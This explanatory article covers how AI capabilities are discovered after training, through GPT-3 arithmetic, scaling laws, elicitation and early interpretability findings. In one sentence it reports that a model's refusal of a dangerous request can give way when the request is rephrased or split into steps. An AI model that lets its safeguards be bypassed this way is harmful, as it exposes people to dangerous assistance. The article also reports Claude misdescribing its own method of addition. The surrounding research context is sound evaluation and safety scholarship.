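# AI Capabilities Discovered After Training

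## How training produces abilities nobody wrote in

To train a large AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers choose a type of network, a body of data and a measure of error, then use weeks or months of computing time to reduce the error. Afterward they test the system to find out what it can do. The tests sometimes reveal abilities that nobody had planned, and users have found others after release. This rarely happens with ordinary software, because somebody has to write a function before a program can perform it.

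A pocket calculator can add 415 and 238 because an engineer gave it a procedure for addition, and anyone can confirm that it can add by reading that procedure. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, can usually add three-digit numbers too, but nobody gave it a procedure. OpenAI's researchers learned how well it could add them by testing it on 2,000 problems.

### What developers choose and what they don't

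An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares most software to a car. People designed the parts, somebody knows what each one is for, and a mechanic can replace a broken part with an identical one. A neural network, by contrast, starts out as a mathematical function full of random numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how strongly each of the network's simple units acts on the next. No engineer sets them by hand. Instead, an algorithm called backpropagation works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error on the current examples. The training program makes those changes and moves on to more examples. After training, the weights still look random to a human reader, but the network may be able to write stories or do arithmetic. CSET quotes the phrase "discovered, not designed" to describe the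 specifics of what a new model can do.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists many decisions that GPT-3's developers made, none of which mentions arithmetic. They gave the model 175 billion weights in 96 layers and limited it to taking in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. They trained it to predict the next token, using 300 billion tokens of text, about 60 percent of it from filtered web pages and 3 percent from Wikipedia.

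Developers now train models for particular skills more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a second stage, after pre-training, in which a model may get positive feedback for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Systems specialised for mathematics reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. In this second stage, developers supply the problems and the marking scheme, but the methods for solving them still come from training, and nobody specifies what else the model will learn.

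### Predicting the next word

In pre-training the network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the text runs "The sum of 415 and 238 is" and the next token is 653. If the network gave 653 a probability of one half, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Had it given 653 one chance in a hundred, the loss would be about 4.6. Loss, in other words, measures how badly the model predicts, and over a text of N tokens it is the average

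$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A network that can add will put more probability on 653, so learning to add reduces the loss. Memorising common sums or learning roughly how large the answer should be also reduces it, and a developer can't tell from the loss which of these the network has learned. Sums also make up so little of 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary prose that the average loss would barely change if the network never learned to add.

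To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall. Familiarity with the numbers does seem to help, though. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, reports that arithmetic accuracy rises with how often the numbers occur in text.

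In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) later looked inside three other models, all mid-sized, to see how they add numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represents a number by its position on several dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps per turn, and by its size along a straight line. To add two numbers, the model adds their turns. On the ten-step dial, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 8 is eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. To check that the dials affect the answer, the researchers gave one of the models a sum with the first number changed, then put back an internal state for the original number that they had rebuilt from the dials and the line alone. This restored the original answer nearly as strongly as the genuine state did (7.21 against 8.34 on their measure).

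Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence about its abilities, and researchers have to run experiments to find out how it adds, which they wouldn't need to do with a calculator. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) started from the expectation that a model good at addition would have learned general rules, but found that Google's Gemma-2-2b had not.

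### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict the loss itself rather well. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that it falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computation grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form of such a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A C^{-\alpha}.$$

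C stands for model size, data or computation. L∞ is the level that the loss can't fall below, however large C gets. A is a positive constant, and α sets how fast the loss above L∞ shrinks as C grows. In language models α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove about 11 percent of the loss above L∞. The law is a fit to measurements, and the slope can differ from one setting to another, so predictions beyond the measured range can always be wrong.

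Companies can still commit large sums based on the formula, even though it has no term for performance on addition or any other specific task. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares the purchase to a "mystery box" because a laboratory can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones.

### Getting an ability out of a finished model

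People use a trained model by giving it a prompt, which is the text it has to continue. Bowman's example is "The translation of 'cat' in French is". A prompt that includes worked examples is called a few-shot prompt. One in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* gives 15 + 85 = 100 and 65 + 12 = 77, then ends with 43 + 90 = for the model to complete. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights.

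The number of worked examples in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got 34.2 percent of three-digit addition problems right with no examples, 65.5 percent with one, and 80.4 percent with fifty. But more examples don't always help. The next-smaller model, with 13 billion weights, scored 15.4 percent with one example and 8.4 percent with fifty. Testers therefore have to try different approaches to find a model's best performance, and this work is called elicitation.

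Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, fine-tuned to break numbers into digits before adding. It did well on four- and five-digit sums, where GPT-3 did poorly. Fine-tuning, prompting and adding software tools are all post-training enhancements, which improve a finished model's performance without repeating the main training run.

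Fine-tuning gives less clear evidence than prompting that a model already had an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent abilities, which a prompt or a small change to the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which the model needs training to acquire. When a model learns to add well from a few thousand examples, it can be hard to tell whether the training brought out a latent ability or taught a new one.

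### Three kinds of not knowing

A developer can be ignorant of a model's abilities in three ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Developers may not know before training which abilities a model will develop. OpenAI trained eight models of the GPT-3 design. With fifty worked examples, the six smallest all got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right, the seventh got 8.4 percent and the largest 80.4 percent. The largest model's score would have been hard to predict from the first six, though researchers dispute whether such jumps are as sudden as they look. Training a model for longer can also produce unexpected abilities. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, from March 2024, describes how two OpenAI researchers tried to teach a model to add and got one that had only memorised its examples. They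 accidentally left some of the runs going for days instead of hours, which produced a model that could do new sums. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, still lists capabilities that "sometimes emerge unpredictably" among the obstacles to managing risk.

A trained model may have abilities that nobody has tested. OpenAI knew about GPT-3's three-digit addition because its staff thought to test it. A language model accepts any text, so there are always tests that nobody has written. According to Bowman, people seem to have discovered GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt only after training it, and its ability to reason in written steps only several months after its wide release.

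People can also know that a model has an ability but underestimate it. GPT-3 got one in three sums right when given only the question, but four in five when the prompt included fifty solved sums first. The gap between what people know a model can do and what it could do with better elicitation is called its capability overhang. Testers cannot be sure they have closed this gap because, as CSET puts it, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

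### Two meanings of "emergence"

Writers often call such abilities emergent, but the word causes trouble, and CSET distinguishes two uses of it. The older one comes from the study of complex systems, where a property of the whole is emergent if it is hard to work out from the parts, as an ant colony's behaviour is hard to work out from single ants. In this broad sense, everything a neural network learns is emergent. The narrow sense dates from the early 2020s and covers abilities that small models lack and large ones have, where the gain is sudden and the small models showed no sign of it.

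The claim that developers discover abilities after training requires only the broad sense. Even if every ability grew along a smooth curve, developers could foresee only the abilities they had thought to plot, such as three-digit addition, and the curve for addition would still depend on whether testers asked plain questions or included fifty examples in the prompt. A critic who shows that a famous jump was an artefact of the scoring has a real point against the narrow claim, but has not shown that anyone knew in advance what the model could do.

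A network that plays only Go also has abilities nobody wrote in, since it learned its skill in training, but its developers know what it is for. Developers know far less about what a system can do when its abilities are both learned and general. GPT-3 was an early foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Safety questions mostly concern frontier models, the foundation models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models have the widest range of untried uses.

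### What a model can do and what it usually does

A raw pre-trained model given the question "What is 415 plus 238?" may well continue with another arithmetic question, because questions in its training text often came in lists. What a model usually does is its tendency. Its capability is what it can do under some input and with some set of tools, even if no one has seen it do so yet. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a failure does not prove that the ability is missing.

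*The Master Key Hypothesis* sets a stricter standard, counting a capability as present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. This is easier to measure, but whether GPT-3 "can add" then depends on which prompts go into the average. The looser definition suits questions of safety better, because one person who finds the right prompt can use the ability. It has to exclude prompts that contain the answer, since those show only that the model can copy. One score is also not enough to establish a capability, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that it has to be inferred from performance on a variety of tasks.

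Training can change how a model tends to behave without changing what it can do. Bowman describes models that are more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seems poorly educated, although the same models do better with other users. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model that refuses a dangerous request will sometimes comply once the user rephrases it or splits it into steps.

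### Kinds of evidence

Looking inside a trained network can show that it uses a method no one wrote, though only for the few abilities that researchers have taken the time to trace. Comparing models of different sizes shows whether small models had early signs of the abilities found in large ones. Forecasts fairly test whether people could foresee an ability if they were written down before the results came in. Prompting experiments leave the model's weights unchanged, so a better score means that earlier tests understated what the same model could do.

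Some abilities are discovered only after a model is finished. Reports of these discoveries give little idea of how common such abilities are, because the ones nobody has found go unreported. To measure how much testing misses, researchers need a model whose abilities they already know. For instance, they can hide an ability in a model and see whether testers find it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test a wider range of abilities when hundreds of people contribute tasks, because one company's staff will think of only so many.

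## Structure found inside neural networks before large language models

More than thirty years before GPT-3, researchers were already finding structure inside neural networks that nobody had asked for. The first of these networks were small enough that their builders could draw every weight on a page. Later ones had thousands of units, so researchers had to invent ways to work out what a unit does. Some of their best-known findings have turned out to be weaker than they first appeared.

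### Family trees and made-up sentences

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation and some networks trained with it. These networks had hidden units between the input and the output. A developer specifies the inputs and the desired outputs, but not what the hidden units respond to.

One network was trained to tell whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical, using only two hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, each hidden unit gave the two digits of a mirrored pair weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted digits of a symmetrical row such as 101101 added up to zero and both hidden units stayed off. The network had also learned, without being programmed to, to weight the three pairs in the ratio 1:2:4, so a mismatch in one pair could never cancel out mismatches in the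 others. If the row was asymmetrical, one of the hidden units came on and shut off the output.

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gives the fuller account of another network, which learned about two families, one English and one Italian. The two family trees had 12 people each and the same shape. Together they yielded 104 facts about relationships such as father, niece and aunt. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to turn on the output units for the right people. To make the problem hard, Hinton gave each person a separate input unit, so that nothing in the input marked Colin as young or English.

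The 24 input units for people fed into only six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton drew the weights from each person to each hidden unit. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. These features help with the task because knowing that Colin belongs to the youngest generation, for example, narrows down who his aunts can be.

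None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton explained that every relationship term on his list, from father to niece, already fixes the sex of the answer, so knowing the first person's sex doesn't help predict it. One of the hidden units for relationships did encode the sex of the answer. He thought encoding a person's sex would have been more useful if the list had included a word like "spouse". A small choice about vocabulary therefore affected which concepts the network learned.

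Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in another, which started from different random weights. The test was small but hard, because the network had never seen the first person in any of the questions paired with the right answer during training. It therefore couldn't succeed by remembering which names went together.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network that was closer to a modern language model. It learned to predict each next word in 10,000 random sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". A program generated the sentences from 13 classes of words, including humans, food and verbs of destruction, but the network received only the words, each represented by its own arbitrary code.

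After training the network, Elman recorded the activity of its 150 hidden units each time a word appeared, averaged the recordings for each of the 29 words, and used a program to group similar averages into a tree. The tree split into nouns and verbs. The nouns split into animate and inanimate things, and the animals into large and small. Elman then put a new word, "zog", wherever "man" would have appeared. Without any further training, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree.

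A footnote in Elman's paper credits Tony Plate with a reason for caution. The hidden units also reflect the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of words, so the average hidden-unit patterns for those words would look alike even if the network had learned nothing. The same problem applies to zog, since it had all of man's neighbours. The remedy is to group individual occurrences of words without averaging them first. The network's predictions are better evidence that it had learned something about word order. They came close to the true frequencies of the possible next words, with an average cosine of 0.916 (1 would mean identical proportions).

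Elman also trained a smaller network to predict the next letter in a stream of sentences, with no spaces or other markers to show where words began. Its error jumped at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so the error alone was enough to roughly locate the start of words.

### Faces and cats without labels

Hinton and Elman had put the structure into their data themselves, so they knew what to look for. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used much messier data in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections on them for three days on 1,000 machines. The training objective penalised the network for failing to rebuild a frame from its internal code and encouraged it to group similar features together. The frames had no labels, and nothing in the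 objective was specific to faces.

The team tested whether a face detector had formed anyway, using 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counting an image as a face if the unit's activity was above the threshold. The best unit classified 81.7 percent of the images correctly, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". The best units for human bodies and cat faces scored 76.7 and 74.8 percent in similar tests.

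Choosing the best-scoring unit from many and reporting its score on the same images overstates how well it performs. Le and colleagues ran the same search on the network before training, when its weights were still random, and the best unit for faces scored 67.0 percent, so luck in the search explains only a small part of the result. They also trained the network again after removing every frame in which a separate program found a face. The best unit then scored 72.5 percent, slightly below the 74.0 percent of the best simple template cut from a training image.

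The team used two methods to find out what excites a unit, and both are still common. They sorted the test images by the unit's activity and looked at the top ones. They also had a program adjust an artificial image, step by step, to make the unit as active as possible. In symbols, if f(x) is the unit's activity for an image x, the program looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = 1} f(x),$$

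where the condition stops it from simply turning up the contrast. Both methods turned up faces. Each has a weakness, though, since the top images can reflect noise and the program can get stuck on an image that isn't the best one.

The face detector was only partly a surprise, because Le and colleagues had set out to learn whether one could form without labels. They also checked for cats because cats are common on YouTube.

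### King, man, woman and queen

A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that it learns in training. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined these vectors and found them "surprisingly good" at capturing regularities in language. In the most famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". Nobody had designed the training task, language modelling, to produce vectors that could be added and subtracted in this way.

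The arithmetic is easy to follow with vectors of two numbers. Suppose that man is (1, 1), woman is (1, 2), king is (5, 1) and queen is (5, 2). Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (5 - 1 + 1,\; 1 - 1 + 2) = (5, 2) = \text{queen}.$$

The step from man to woman is (0, 1), and so is the step from king to queen. Real vectors are much longer and the sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so the usual method picks the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction:

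$$\arg\max_{w}\, \cos(w,\; \text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman}).$$

The standard test, however, doesn't allow king, man or woman as the answer, which can change the result. If woman were at (1, 1.5) and queen at (5, 3), the sum would be (5, 1.5), which is 0.5 away from king and 1.5 away from queen. King would be the nearest word by both distance and direction, but the test would return queen because it excludes king.

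Real word vectors often behave like this second example. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) recounts Tal Linzen's observation that, without the rule excluding input words, the method usually returns one of them, most often the one in king's position. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) found that adding the difference between two word vectors typically moves the starting vector too little to reach a different word. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) reports that excluding the input words "drastically improves" scores and may bias the results.

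Linzen's *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) makes a related objection. If "queen" is already the nearest neighbour of "king", the method will return "queen" regardless of the vectors for "man" and "woman". Linzen proposed comparing each score with that of a simpler method that omits the step from "man" to "woman", since only the difference can count as evidence for the arithmetic.

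The vectors may still contain a regularity that the test measures badly. In the second example above, the steps from man to woman and from king to queen point in the same direction and differ only in length. But *Analogies minus analogy test* concludes that the steps in real vectors aren't similar enough to support the arithmetic, so the famous equation poorly summarizes what the models had learned.

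### Beds, lamps and buildings

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs to tell apart 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The photographs were labeled only by kind of place, not by the objects in them.

The researchers first took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed one piece at a time, always the piece that mattered least to the classification, until the network got the place wrong. The last version of each photograph it still got right contained the bed in 87 percent of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96 percent of bookstores.

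For each unit, they then found the photographs that activated it most, covered a small patch of each photograph in about 5,000 different positions, and recorded where the patch changed the unit's response. This showed which part of the picture the unit was responding to. Workers hired online looked at the top 60 pictures for each unit, wrote down what the pictures had in common and marked the ones that didn't fit. In one of the later layers, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding most strongly to a different type. A network of the same design trained on labelled objects had fewer object detectors than this one.

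Zhou and colleagues also asked why the network had learned these objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in photographs, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful clue for identifying the place. Someone might well have guessed beforehand that a network would learn to detect beds in order to recognise bedrooms, but it would have been harder to guess that six of its units would detect lamps.

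A lamp detector's top 60 pictures can make it look more accurate than it is, because they leave out the lamps it misses and the other things it responds to weakly. The team therefore checked the units against a separate set of photographs in which people had marked every object. Many units located their objects well, but 115 of the 256 units in that layer didn't detect objects at all. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the network relied on textures or parts of objects as well.

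### Single units in networks that process text

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. The networks had memory cells, units that can hold a value from one character to the next. To see what a cell did, the researchers coloured each character of a text by the cell's activity at that point.

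One cell tracked line length by starting each line at a high value and falling with every character until the line ended. Another was active inside quotation marks, and another grew more active as code became more deeply indented. Such cells help the network predict the next character, since a closing quotation mark, for example, is likely only if a quotation is open. The quotation cell tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although the training method could directly learn dependencies across only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells form on short passages and then generalize to longer ones.

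The researchers showed persuasive coloured text for only a few cells, which were the ones people could interpret. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) points out that it is hard to draw firm or quantitative conclusions from single cells, and that the method becomes less useful as networks grow. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) says that most units have no clear interpretation, and cites evidence that the interpretable ones matter no more to a network's performance than the rest.

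Researchers can test whether a unit matters by removing it, for instance by fixing its output at zero, and measuring how much worse the network does. If performance hardly changes, either the network wasn't using the unit or other units can do the same job. Researchers can also set a unit to a chosen value and see whether the network's output changes as expected.

The best-known example of forcing a unit to a chosen value comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. They then asked whether the network's internal state showed if a review was favourable.

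They used a simple classifier, which researchers call a probe. It takes the activities of all the units, h, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Fitting the probe to labelled reviews sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the network unchanged. Radford and colleagues penalised large weights in a way that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. When they looked at which units contributed most, they found that one tracked sentiment by itself.

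On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this single unit classified 92.30 percent correctly. A probe that used all 4,096 units got 92.88 percent, and the best system of the time, which was trained on the task itself, got 94.09 percent. On a different set, made up of single sentences from film reviews, the full probe scored 91.8 percent. The previous record was 90.2 percent, and the probe needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat it.

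A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers held the sentiment unit at a fixed value while the network wrote reviews. With the unit at 1, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it complained about wasted time and money. The control was imperfect, possibly because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. One of the negative reviews began with "Great little item".

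Radford and colleagues' figures don't quite establish their conclusion that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment was in this one unit. Adding other units to the probe would improve its score very little even if many of them carried copies of the same information. To rule this out, one would have to remove the unit and measure how well the others predict sentiment.

The researchers had chosen product reviews because they hoped the network would learn to represent sentiment, but they hadn't designed it to do so in a single unit, and they called it an open question why one had formed. What the network learned also depended heavily on its training data. Because it was trained only on reviews, it did poorly at judging how closely related two sentences were when the sentences described pictures.

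### Hide-and-seek and Spider-Man

A network's behavior sometimes shows that it has learned something unplanned, without anyone examining its internals. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of simulated players learn hide-and-seek by trial and error in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The objective concerned only hiding and seeking. Players learned to build shelters out of boxes, which led others to discover that they could use ramps to get over obstacles. The researchers counted six such phases, each of which forced the opposing team to adapt.

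OpenAI's researchers made tool use possible by supplying the boxes and ramps, but they didn't write any of the strategies. The main doubt about readable units, such as one that responds to lamps, is whether they affect what the network does. That doubt doesn't apply here, because a player that climbs a ramp is plainly using it.

In early 2021, OpenAI presented CLIP, a vision system that had learned by matching pictures with text. Two months later, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reported that CLIP had a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". By contrast, the person detector in an older vision network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

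Gabriel Goh found the first multimodal neuron in CLIP, according to the author notes of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh 2021). Neuroscience inspired the work. A 2005 study of the human brain had reported a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, as Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains. The researchers examined CLIP with Microscope, a tool that displays what individual neurons respond to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

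A photograph, a drawing and a word can all go with the same caption, so it makes sense that training on pictures together with text would lead one neuron to respond to all three. Still, no one had trained CLIP specifically to form a Spider-Man neuron. Mixing words and pictures also left CLIP vulnerable to misleading text. Goh's team found that attaching a written label to an object could make CLIP identify the object as whatever the label named.

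### What work on language models has confirmed and corrected

The 2025 research on addition in language models, which found dials and parallel paths, confirmed that networks develop methods nobody gave them. It also counts against looking for one unit per concept, because the dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark found are patterns across a model's internal state. Hinton's 1986 paper "Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts" had already treated a concept as a pattern of activity over many units.

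Researchers now also ask for stronger evidence. Elman's evidence was a tree diagram, and Karpathy and colleagues used coloured text. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test goes further than forcing the sentiment unit up or down. They replaced a model's internal state with one rebuilt from their description of it, to check whether the description was accurate enough to work in place of the original.

Changing a model's internal state can also help bring out latent abilities, but researchers still need some idea of what to look for. Le and colleagues found a cat detector because they had 10,000 pictures of cats to test with, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a method of addition because they gave their models addition problems. Researchers have no such examples for an ability that nobody has thought of.

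## The 2022 argument that large models are predictable overall and surprising in detail

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers could predict how well a large model would perform in general but not which specific things it would be able to do. They used this mismatch to explain why companies were racing to build systems whose effects they couldn't foresee. They acknowledged that other researchers had already made most of the individual points. Their contribution was to combine these points and add some experiments.

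According to the paper, four features set large generative models apart. Their general performance improves smoothly as they grow, but their performance on a specific task can improve abruptly. They accept any input, so whole areas of ability can stay unknown until somebody happens to ask the right question. Their outputs are open-ended, so even a person who knows the model and the question can't be sure what the answer will be.

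Developers can know only so much about a model before training because some capabilities improve abruptly. Their knowledge is still limited after training because the model accepts open-ended inputs. These two claims need separate evidence, and the paper's evidence for them varies in quality.

### Smooth averages

Smooth general improvement has two parts. Loss follows the scaling laws as long as model size, data and computation grow together, since too little of one limits the gains from the others. Lower loss also tends to come with better scores on many tasks, on average. Ganguli and colleagues add in a footnote that this doesn't guarantee smooth progress on any particular task, and that the tasks people measure may not be the only ones that matter.

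To show how a company might use such a trend, the researchers had language models predict film ratings. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation, listed films the person had already rated from 1 to 5, and named another film to rate. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error, fell steadily from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion weights to match that system, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3. The forecast therefore gave a company good reason not to spend money on building one for this purpose. But to make the forecast, someone first had to think of using a language model to predict film ratings.

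Later work supports the claim about averages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation used to train the model. The paper also notes that performance on individual tasks is often unpredictable even when overall performance is predictable.

### The weather analogy

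Ganguli and colleagues compare abrupt gains to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. The arithmetic behind the comparison is simple. A model's loss is a weighted average over all the kinds of text it has to predict:

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the text that is of kind k and $L_k$ is the loss on that kind. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model gives the right answer one chance in two instead of one in a hundred. Its loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.7, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0000039.

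The analogy is weaker in other ways. Seasonal averages are steady because warm and cold days cancel out, but gains in ability mostly go in one direction, so their average is smooth only if the jumps are small or happen at different model sizes. A forecaster who can't predict Tuesday's temperature still knows there will be one and roughly what range it will fall in, whereas nobody has a full list of a model's possible abilities. The analogy shows that jumps could exist without disturbing the average, but only measurement can show whether they do. The team said it wasn't clear when or why they happen.

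### Three curves

The first example is GPT-3's three-digit addition. Accuracy was below 1 percent in every model with fewer than 13 billion weights, 8 percent at 13 billion, and 80 percent at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues call this a "hockey stick" graph.

But OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the graph can't show how steep the rise was within that gap. Brown and colleagues also found that two-digit addition improved at smaller sizes, from 8.9 percent at 2.7 billion weights to 11.9 percent at 6.7 billion and 55.5 percent at 13 billion. Someone watching those scores might well have guessed that three-digit addition would improve next.

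The second example is Gopher, a family of language models from DeepMind, tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30 percent, where guessing would get 25, and the 280-billion model scored 60 percent. The gap between model sizes is even wider than in the first example. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on the family, lists no model between 7.1 and 280 billion weights, so a gradual climb could have produced the same points on the graph. MMLU is also an average over 57 subjects, so it is an odd choice for illustrating abrupt changes in specific abilities.

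The size at which a score rises sharply depends on how developers train the model, so 280 billion parameters is not a general threshold. A month after the Anthropic paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that Chinchilla, a much smaller DeepMind model, had scored 67.6 percent on the same exams.

The third example comes from Google models that write short computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved their problem rose very little as model size increased a hundredfold, then rose from 6 to 13 percent as size doubled from 68 billion to about 138 billion weights.

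*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), the original study, makes this look less surprising. Each model wrote 80 programs per problem, and the study reported two scores. One was the share of all programs that worked, which is the score in the Anthropic paper. The other, the share of problems for which at least one program worked, rose more predictably, in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. The two scores can diverge because the second counts a problem as solved whether two of its programs work or 60 do.

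The share of working programs also depended heavily on the questions. When Austin and colleagues cleaned up the wording and tests of a set of problems, the largest model's share on 100 of them rose from 20.8 to 31.9 percent, a bigger gain than from doubling the model's size.

Each point on these curves also comes from a single trained model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small networks many times from different random starting points. On an addition task, the runs tended to either succeed or fail. As the networks grew, the chance of success rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Training only one network per size could therefore show a sudden jump even when the chance of success was rising gradually.

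### How common are jumps?

Three examples picked to illustrate a phenomenon can't show how common it is. Brown and colleagues' paper alone contains three different patterns. The eight GPT-3 models got steadily better at restoring words whose letters had been shifted around in a cycle, from 4.6 percent for the smallest to 37.9 percent for the largest. On words with stray punctuation inserted, the three largest models scored 11, 27 and 67 percent, a much steeper climb. None of the eight could restore a word spelled backwards more than half a percent of the time.

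DeepMind's comparison covered far more tasks. The 280-billion-parameter Gopher model beat the best smaller model by more than a quarter on 79 of 152 tasks and by less than that on 57, and did not improve on the other 16. Its accuracy at recognising figures of speech rose from 16.8 to 52.7 percent, but it did worse than a smaller model in high-school mathematics. These results show that gains are very uneven, which is a large part of the Anthropic argument, though the fortyfold gap in size again makes it hard to tell how sudden the gains were.

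Ganguli and colleagues wrote that jumps occur in "only a minority of tasks" but are "not especially rare". They called this impression anecdotal and gave no count of such tasks.

Later research suggests the 2022 paper was about right on jumps but could have made a stronger claim about unpredictability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may come from the way researchers measure performance, though the cause is still disputed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that most tasks have no predictable scaling law. Some scores jump suddenly, some vary without a trend, and some improve and then get worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Lourie and colleagues' finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably.

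### Predicting who will reoffend

For open-ended inputs, the team tested an ability that no one should want from a language model, predicting whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime within two years, using 137 features that don't include race. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, compared them with whether those people reoffended, and found the scores inaccurate and racially biased.

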